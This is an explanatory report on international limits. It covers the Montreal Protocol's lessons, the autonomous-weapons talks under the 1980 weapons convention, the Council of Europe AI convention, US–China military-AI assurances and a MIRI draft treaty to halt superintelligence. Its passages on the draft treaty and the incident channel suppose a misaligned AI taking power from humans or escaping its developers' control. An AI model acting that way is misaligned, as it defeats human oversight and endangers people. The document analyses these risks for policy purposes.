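Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the production and consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Protocol controls. The ozone layer recovers slowly because old foams and refrigerators still leak these chemicals, and some CFCs survive in the atmosphere for a century. According to Perfil's *Qué es el Protocolo de Montreal*, assessments by UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization project that, if current controls continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Measurements already show that the total amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the atmosphere is falling.

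UNEP also estimates that by 2030 the treaty will be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year, according to a speech reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Protecting the ozone layer for people, nature and climate stability*. That figure depends on a model of a world without the Protocol, but the treaty almost certainly reduces skin cancer, because CFC use was growing again in the mid-1980s.

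In May 2018, researchers led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of CFC-11 had unexpectedly risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency soon found Chinese companies using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. In 2019 other scientists used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half or more of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

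China disputed the scale but inspected factories, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted producers. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise. This was a success for atmospheric monitoring, since the official reports had shown no sign of the illegal production. But the production had gone on for several years, and scientists could locate it only because monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Many other regions lack such coverage.

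There are now similar doubts about HFC-23, a by-product of making some refrigerants, because atmospheric measurements indicate higher emissions than countries report. Campaigners quoted in KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* also want action on nitrous oxide and some short-lived chemicals that threaten the ozone layer.

### The Kigali Amendment of 2016

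Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another replacement for CFCs, do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to reduce them too. Industrial countries began with a 10 per cent cut in 2019 and must reach 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries froze consumption in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. A smaller group, including India, starts in 2028 and must cut 85 per cent by 2047. Very hot countries can obtain further delays for some equipment.

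The HFC schedule never reaches zero, and because it is an amendment, it binds only the states that accept it. By September 2026, 174 of the Protocol's 198 parties had accepted it, according to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc* (2026). Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026) reports that Iran blames American and Israeli attacks on its infrastructure for delaying its ratification. The ban on trading HFCs with states outside the amendment does not begin until 2033, so those states have less reason to ratify quickly for now. Full implementation of the amendment could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

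### Why it worked, and what weapons treaties lacked

Mostafa Tolba, who led UNEP during the negotiations, called Montreal a "start and strengthen" agreement. *Climate action whose time is here*, in The New Indian Express, credits him with the view that limited cuts gave governments the experience and confidence to make stricter ones. This fits the sequence of events, but Tolba had helped to create the treaty. Other staged agreements also began modestly without growing much stricter, and the ozone case had several other advantages.

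Substitutes were probably the most important factor. People wanted cold food and working air conditioners rather than CFCs themselves, and large chemical companies expected to sell the replacements. The treaty also helped create these replacements, because manufacturers had little reason to invest in them while CFCs were cheap and legal. The case of methyl bromide supports this explanation. The same treaty and voting rules applied to it, but farmers had fewer good alternatives, and its phase-out was slower and more disputed.

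It also helped that a few companies made most CFCs, with DuPont alone producing about a quarter. Governments could control a small number of factories instead of millions of refrigerators. This advantage can fade, as it did in the later CFC-11 case, when small producers had learned to make the chemical and did so illegally.

The harm was also gradual, because one country's violation added to a worldwide total over years. The illegal CFC-11 probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery by only about a year. Other governments could investigate and wait for China to act without putting themselves in immediate danger. A state that discovers a rival's secret nuclear or biological programme may not have time to investigate and wait.

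Finally, scientists could detect emissions in the air without entering factories. Weapons treaties have sometimes had this advantage. The 1963 test ban relied on remote detection of atmospheric explosions, but underground tests, gas stockpiles and biological laboratories are much easier to hide.

The naval treaties help show which conditions matter most. Warships also had few producers and took years to build, but the naval limits still collapsed. Japan wanted a fleet that could match its rivals', and no substitute would have given it the same security unless the rivals also gave something up. A country that stopped using CFCs before its neighbours faced some extra costs, but it did not become more vulnerable to attack. It also benefited from its own cuts, because the ozone layer protected its people too. Trade sanctions worked for a similar reason, since a state outside the Protocol lost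 customers, whereas a state outside a weapons treaty keeps the weapon and may gain an advantage over those that gave it up.

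## What governments have agreed about AI: weapons talks, a European convention and a US–China channel

No treaty limits the development of AI the way the Montreal Protocol limits CFCs. Governments have made weaker commitments on narrower questions. The members of the 1980 convention on conventional weapons have agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and some principles for using them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has adopted a convention on AI. The United States and China have exchanged assurances about military AI and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents.

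| Commitment | Is it binding? | What it leaves out | Next step promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles on autonomous weapons, September 2026 | No | Attacks in which people choose the specific target and the time | A recommendation on legal form in 2028 |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify it, once it is in force | Defence, national security and most unreleased systems | Each party must consider whether some uses need a ban |
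| US–China statement, November 2024 | No | Every military use except the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | Undefined | A meeting by November 2026 |
| US–China understanding, November 2026 | No, and it is unwritten | Undefined | None announced |

### The blinding-laser protocol of 1995

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often point to an earlier success in the same forum. In October 1995 the members of the 1980 convention adopted a protocol on blinding lasers, which entered into force in July 1998. It prohibits parties from using laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, whether or not they wear glasses, and from transferring such weapons to anyone. Parties may still make and keep them. The protocol also does not cover blindness caused incidentally by lawful uses of lasers, such as disabling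 a tank's sights.

Armies had developed blinding lasers but had hardly used them. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable model, and the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted system. The American government had opposed a ban but changed its position shortly before the conference, and the Pentagon cancelled the rifle system that October. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since. The protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

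The protocol banning blinding lasers shows that the major military powers can agree by consensus to give up a weapon before their armies depend on it. Sceptics reply that these lasers were unusually easy to give up. The ban covers one effect of one kind of device, and armies kept the lasers they valued most, for measuring distances and guiding bombs. By contrast, engineers can add autonomy to drones, missiles, ships and guns, often by changing software. Some armies already use it, so a new treaty would come too late to be purely preventive.

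The precedent therefore supports a narrow prohibition more strongly than it supports a general ban on autonomous weapons. A rule against autonomous weapons that target people would be fairly similar to the laser protocol, because it too would forbid one use of a technology and leave the others lawful. But armies may value these weapons much more than they valued blinding lasers.

### Prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others

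Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks a target without further approval. It compares sensor data with a stored description of possible targets. The operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Some of these weapons do not use AI. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

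Most governments and campaigners that want a treaty propose to prohibit the autonomous weapons they consider unacceptable and to regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law protecting victims of war, would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and limit, as well as those designed or used to target people.

ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that the ban on autonomous weapons that target people should apply "in all circumstances", wording similar to that in the biological and chemical weapons conventions. The ban would cover development as well as use. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects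 these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

For the remaining autonomous weapons, the Red Cross wants to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus, by contrast, is a lawful target only while an army is using it, and the weapon may strike after the soldiers have got off.

The United States and Russia answer that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. This is plausible for a weapon that recognises missile launchers more reliably than a tired operator, but the Red Cross proposal would leave that weapon lawful. The American and Russian argument is harder to apply to attacks on people, because a machine would have to recognise when a soldier is trying to surrender or is too badly wounded to fight.

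### What the experts agreed in September 2026

A group of government experts had a mandate from 2023 to write the elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group was open to all 128 members of the convention and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired its 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

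The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by an operator. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the time. According to the chair's explanation in a United Nations transcript from 4 September, the exclusion applies if officers pick out a particular enemy formation and decide when to strike it. If they specify only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the machine decides which ones to attack, the weapon fits the description. The test is what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. Several delegations had proposed a test based on purpose or primary function, which could have let a government exempt a weapon by describing it differently.

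The elements call for responsible human command and control. Armies should limit an operation's types of target, area, duration and scale, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should guard against biased data and automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's judgement too readily. People cannot transfer their responsibility to the machine.

None of this creates a new legal duty. Armed forces must already distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye said that the word "must" in the text referred only to obligations that each state already had. It also opposed using the elements as a step towards a binding treaty.

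Delegations disagree about how much the text achieved, even as a statement of principle. France said that it contained clear prohibitions, according to a United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The Red Cross later said that the experts had merely restated general principles, and that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had been removed despite wide support. The Red Cross's reading seems more accurate, because a prohibition that only repeats existing law does not require an army to give up any particular weapon. The agreement on what an autonomous weapon is may still be useful, since governments had failed to reach one for about ten years.

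### Two more years, with the legal form undecided

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and closed in the early hours of the 21st. It endorsed the elements and told the experts to turn them into an instrument "without prejudging its nature". In 2028 the experts must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The table below, based on 日本時事新聞, compares this mandate with the main proposals.

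| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Mandate adopted | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

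The United States argued that governments could apply a non-binding document at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise it easily as technology and military practice changed. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about ratification has some merit, since the laser protocol took almost three years to enter into force. However, the American timetable would have produced a first version two years later than the draft protocol that Austria and its partners wanted. A non-binding document also gives other governments less to rely on if one of them ignores it.

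Russia's position is similar. It told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that there is no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and said taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia probably prefers this forum partly because the convention's consensus rule lets it block any protocol it dislikes.

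Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Panama suggested that if governments only wanted to repeat the same debate, five days a year would be enough. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. During the conference, the campaign counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

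That majority could not decide the outcome. The conference president said some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The members also failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not formally review how the existing protocols were working. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" that left a binding agreement possible, according to Anews. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

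The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, because the experts must write an instrument instead of a list of elements. But they must also adopt their report by consensus, so a single government can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. Even if they recommend one, states would have to agree on the text and ratify it.

Supporters could instead take the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can act. On 29 October the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A treaty from the Assembly might well be stricter, as the mine ban was after its supporters left the same consensus forum, but the states with the most advanced weapons might not join. South Africa wants negotiations on a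 treaty, but warned in September against moving them elsewhere.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is intended to be legally binding, but it barely covers weapons or the development of more powerful AI. The Council of Europe adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, Canada, Japan and other non-European countries took part in the talks and may join.

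Parties to the European convention must ensure that the use of AI by public authorities, and by companies acting for them, is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce the risks, keep enough information for people to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and provide remedies. Where appropriate, they must make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. Each party must have a body to oversee compliance at home and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining.

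The duties are looser for private companies acting on their own behalf. During the talks, the United States wanted to leave these companies out, while the European Union wanted to cover them fully. Under the compromise, each party must address the risks from private companies, either by applying the convention's rules to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

Other exemptions matter more for dangerous AI. The convention does not cover national defence, which is outside the Council of Europe's remit. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a far more capable model than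 any in existence without triggering most of the convention's duties, if it kept the model and its tests inside the laboratory.

The convention refers to bans only in Article 16, which requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can meet this duty by considering the question and deciding that no ban is needed. The article covers particular uses, such as identifying faces in public places, and does not mention limits on how capable a system may become. It is weaker than the disarmament clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which at least commits the parties to negotiate towards a common goal.

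According to the preamble, further agreements may supplement the convention, so states could in principle build on it with protocols, as the ozone negotiators did with the Vienna Convention of 1985. But no timetable exists for a protocol, and an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The convention also lacks the adjustment procedure that allowed parties to the ozone protocol to tighten its limits quickly. A party can leave on about three months' notice without giving a reason.

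The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. By late 2025 more than a dozen states and the European Union had signed it, but too few had ratified it. The United States signed under President Biden, but ratification looks unlikely while the Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI.

### American and Chinese assurances on military AI

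In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed, in a statement both governments published, the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is a political declaration with no inspections or complaints procedure, and later governments are not obliged to repeat it. It also leaves both countries free to use AI in the systems that warn of a missile attack or recommend a response. A president with only a few minutes to act on a false warning from an AI system would still be consistent with the statement, because a human would be making the decision.

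The statement probably required neither side to give up much, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons. It is useful because each country has publicly accepted a limit that the other can cite. Compliance would be very difficult to verify, since an inspector would need access to some of either country's most secret software.

Under President Trump, the two governments moved on to broader AI risks. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the name is misleading. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using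 the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

A more specific American–Soviet agreement of 1971 on nuclear accidents required each government to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Without a similar definition of which AI incidents to report, an American or Chinese official who learns that an AI system has escaped its developers' control can decide that the incident is not serious enough. Governments have a reason to stay silent, since a warning may reveal what their laboratories can do.

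Before another summit in Shenzhen on 18–19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that their interests would not always coincide. Shared testing methods could later help them agree on limits, but neither government has promised to hold back a model that fails a test.

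After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. The understanding sounds much broader than the one of 2024, because it covers military decisions of every kind. But the only public evidence is Bessent's description, and he did not explain what "involved" means. It could count as involvement if a soldier switches on an autonomous weapon that then selects its own targets.

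The understanding also dates from the same week as the Geneva conference, where the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The two positions are compatible only if the understanding either allows autonomous weapons that a person has activated or is not meant to be legally binding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines unless governments define which decisions must remain with people. He said China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. If so, a loosely worded promise is likely to be hard to keep in the situations it is meant for.

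### Calls for human control in the autumn of 2026

Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, describes a call by twenty countries and the European Union, which may be the same text. That call raised the possibility of a global oversight body. Its supporters included Germany, Canada, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but the United States, China and India did not sign.

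The declaration imposes no duties and sets no limit on any system. Its signatories could still influence companies through their own laws and markets, but the most advanced developers are in the United States and China. Trump told the General Assembly the next day that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States would not accept centralised international control. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although he also said the technology had some bad elements and needed watching.

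For now, this rules out a body with authority over American laboratories. Some agreements with the United States remain possible, since it has accepted a dialogue and an incident channel with China. The most likely results in the near term are therefore voluntary rules and exchanges of information.

The UN's work on cyber security suggests that such rules can stay voluntary for a long time. According to the Indian Express column, a first group of government experts met in 2004, and a later group agreed on 11 norms of responsible behaviour in 2015. States reaffirmed the norms in 2021 and have since created a permanent forum, but the norms are still not binding. The columnist thinks they have been useful because they gave governments a common language and a habit of consulting each other. He doubts there will be another ten years to do the same for AI.

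At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to establish a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks by next year, with independent and credible oversight, The Brussels Times reports. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor would have to pursue it. Guterres had also wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but the Geneva conference closed two days before his speech without agreeing to negotiate one.

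## A draft agreement to stop the development of superintelligence

None of the agreements that governments have reached on AI limits how capable a system may become. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft of one that would. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. The draft's fifteen articles would ban superintelligence, cap the computing used to train AI models, and put most specialised AI chips under international monitoring. No government has adopted it. The authors offer it as an example, expect states to divide its contents among several agreements, and describe many of its numbers as guesses.

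The paper's premise is that developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend, before they can build superintelligence. A misaligned superintelligence could then take power from humans and plausibly cause their extinction. The paper does not try to prove this in full. It argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, and cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey shows that many specialists are worried, but nobody has a tested way of measuring such a risk. A government that thought the risk much smaller would find the draft hard to justify. The paper acknowledges that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead and impose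 costs on industry and financial markets.

They also argue that a halt has to cover every country. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained other countries, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore starts with the United States and China and tries to bring in or restrain everyone else.

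### The ban and its definition of superintelligence

Article I prohibits parties from developing or deploying superintelligence "by any means", or trying to. Parties must also prevent others from doing so on their territory, and may not permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. The ban is unconditional in the same sense as those on biological and chemical weapons. But the draft has no clause on war, so a party under attack might claim a right to suspend its obligations in self-defence.

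Article II defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system met this definition, so the draft presumes that unauthorised AI development exceeding the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The chemical and biological conventions often require judging motives, but here inspectors can measure computing instead. The drawback is that the agreement would treat a company that trained an oversized translation model without permission the same as one trying to build superintelligence.

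### What developers may still train

Article IV limits the number of calculations, measured in FLOP, that can be used to train a model. It sets a separate, lower limit for post-training, the further training of a model after its initial training.

| Activity | Scale | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training, including any training of models that predate the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
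| Training or post-training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Small-scale training | Below 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report |
| Running existing models | Any | Allowed, but large groups of chips are monitored |

Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The upper limit is below the scale of leading models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using these models, partly because developers could not recall the many they had released for anyone to download. The limit on post-training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much. The text does not specify whether several rounds of post-training on one model count together, so a developer might try to split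 a large job into small ones.

To train in the monitored range, a developer would have to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the computing power required. Two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials could inspect copies of the model during training and order a pause. They could also exempt activities they considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, even above the upper limit.

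Ideally, the draft agreement would limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. It instead limits computing, which inspectors can measure, much as naval treaties limited tonnage as a substitute for a warship's fighting power. Naval designers responded by getting more out of each ton, and AI developers would have the same incentive to get more out of each calculation.

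### Finding the chips and checking their use

Article V applies to any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Parties would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

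The 120-day deadline looks too short by the paper's own estimates. Under its timetable for finding chips, authorities would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest clusters could take two years. Many parties could therefore miss the deadline without intending to cheat. Unlike the late destruction of chemical weapons, such a delay would be hard to tell from cheating, because inspectors cannot monitor chips that nobody has found.

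Large sites are fairly easy to find. An H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city, and its power lines are visible in satellite images. For smaller sites, governments would rely on sales records, interviews and informants. Smuggling makes the count less certain. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s had already reached China illegally. That range is so wide that even if China registered its chips honestly, American analysts could still think the register was false.

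New chips would be easier to track because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Under Article VI, monitoring would begin at the factory, and a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The governing council could also cap annual production so that no party could stockpile chips and then quickly break out of the agreement. Taiwan would probably not be a party, but it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the paper suggests a similar arrangement.

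Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model. With 2025 methods, chips had to exchange much more data during training than during inference, so slow connections between them could allow inference while making large-scale training impractical. Article VII also provides for cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared computing jobs. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Chips that report their own use securely might take two to five years to develop. Military data centres could receive less intrusive checks, which would make the agreement easier to accept but would limit access to the places where a secret project is most likely.

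### Limits on research

A cap on computing would gradually become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with fewer calculations. Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research: better or cheaper methods of training general-purpose AI, training methods that avoid monitored facilities, improved manufacturing of AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. Officials would either prohibit each restricted project or classify it as controlled, which would allow it to continue under monitoring. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

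Each government would have to create or designate an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers from other countries, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Article X would protect people who report violations, cancel confidentiality agreements that stop them from speaking, and require parties to offer them asylum.

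### A council of two

Article III gives most of the power to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council can admit other members, but it decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and maintain the list of approved techniques. Article XIII lets this body test newly trained models to see whether the limits need to change. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for four years.

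Under Article XI, a government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If this did not settle the dispute, the Council could order extra monitoring, make the government give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

The consensus rule makes it hard to enforce the agreement against either founding member, the United States or China. A state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's decision to make a challenge inspection, but either founding member could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is modeled, does not let the accused state refuse. To compensate, the draft gives both governments everything the Technical Body learns and relies on each country's intelligence agencies to monitor the other, much as the Cold War powers monitored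 each other.

An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes something more like an ordinary international organisation. A conference of all parties would supervise an agency with a 15-member council, which would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Eight votes would always be enough to approve an inspection. The later draft is probably easier for the United States and China to accept, but it offers other governments much less.

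### Which provisions can change

| Provision | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| The ban on superintelligence, the governing structure, unlimited duration, exit terms | The Council, by consensus |
| Training limits, cluster size, approved techniques, research categories, verification methods, exemptions | The Technical Body, unless a Council member vetoes the change |
| Urgent changes to training limits, cluster size or research boundaries | The Director-General alone, for 30 days |

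The provisions in the first row can be changed, but only by formal amendment. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it. Other parties may suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. A state that disliked an amendment could only leave. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments also bind parties that object, but they need much wider support. The earlier version of the draft agreement required either acceptance by every party or a council recommendation that no party rejected within 90 days.

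The consensus rule is meant to protect the limits from pressure to relax them. But it would let either government block a stricter limit, even if better algorithms had made the existing one unsafe. An emergency reduction would lapse after 30 days unless both governments agreed to keep it, whereas the Montreal Protocol's planned 50 per cent cut was to go ahead unless the parties decided otherwise.

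### Measures against states outside the agreement

The draft agreement puts pressure on countries that don't join by restricting its parties' trade with them. Parties may sell AI chips and the equipment for making them to one another, with approval, but would normally have to refuse sales to non-parties. They would also need authorisation to sell other advanced chips to non-parties. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips over the internet, although the paper suggests that parties could forbid this too. These rules resemble the trade restrictions on CFCs, and might work well while a few companies in a few countries control the supply.

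Article XII of the draft agreement allows a party to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state, party or not, is building superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyber attacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They should normally come after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, and they must be necessary and proportionate. The party taking them must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not annex territory or seek to change the government. Other parties promise not to treat these actions as aggression or to retaliate.

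The legal basis is doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments reject a right to strike before an attack is imminent. Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any established sense. The promise not to retaliate would not bind a target that had not joined the agreement. The Council would review each action afterwards, but it needs consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

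### Leaving the agreement, and ending it

Article XV contains the usual supreme-interests clause and lets a party withdraw on 12 months' notice. During that year, the party must transfer its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to the Council's control outside its territory, or make them permanently unusable. This duty is meant to prevent an exit like North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

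After leaving, the state may:

- keep small stocks of chips below the monitored size;
- do research and train small models without reporting to the Technical Body;
- rent chips in other countries, as long as their use stays within the limits.

A state that withdraws from the agreement would not be allowed to keep its large computing clusters, and the remaining parties would normally refuse to sell it new ones. They could also still take Protective Actions against it if there were credible evidence that it was pursuing superintelligence.

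A state that wanted to build superintelligence would have little reason to hand over its chips first. If it refused, the other parties would have to decide whether to use force. They might threaten a small country, but probably not the United States or China. Scher and colleagues mention some technical alternatives, such as switches that would let the two countries permanently disable each other's chips, but don't include them in the draft agreement.

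The agreement has no end date, and its drafters think it might need to last for decades. Their commentary suggests that states could lift the limits once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that their methods worked for superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse were in place. Development might then continue in a single, globally monitored project. The articles contain none of these conditions, so the Council would decide whether to lift the limits.

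### Clauses taken from earlier treaties

| Provision in the draft | Models the authors cite |
|---|---|
| Statement of purpose and general ban | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Numerical limits | Washington naval treaty, 1974 nuclear test treaty, START I (1991) |
| Lists of equipment and sites | Washington naval treaty, START I |
| Monitoring of factories | 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
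| No interference with other states' satellites and sensors | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
| Challenge inspections and disputes | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Secrecy of dangerous research | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
| Withdrawal to protect supreme interests | Chemical Weapons Convention |

The authors say these precedents show that such clauses are feasible, not that they would work for AI. Several have a weak record, including challenge inspections and the naval powers' declarations of tonnage. The duty to dismantle equipment before leaving goes beyond any earlier withdrawal clause the authors readily found. The draft also lacks the standard clause on reservations, so a state could try to join on its own conditions. Nor does it include the standard clause stating how many ratifications would bring it into force.

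### The compute-cap treaty of 2023

A much shorter earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), sets the same upper training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, though the two drafts count operations slightly differently.

| | 2023 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | No development, possession or use | No new training, but existing models may run |
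| Middle range | National regulation from 10²¹ FLOP | Joint inspection from 10²² FLOP |
| Chips | Governments report large concentrations | Registration, consolidation and continuous monitoring |
| Algorithm research | No specific limits | Some research controlled or prohibited |
| International body | Parties promise to negotiate one | Created by the agreement |
| Entry into force | 60 days after the second ratification | Not stated |
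| Non-parties | No special measures | Trade restrictions and possible force |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | 12 months' notice and removal of chips |

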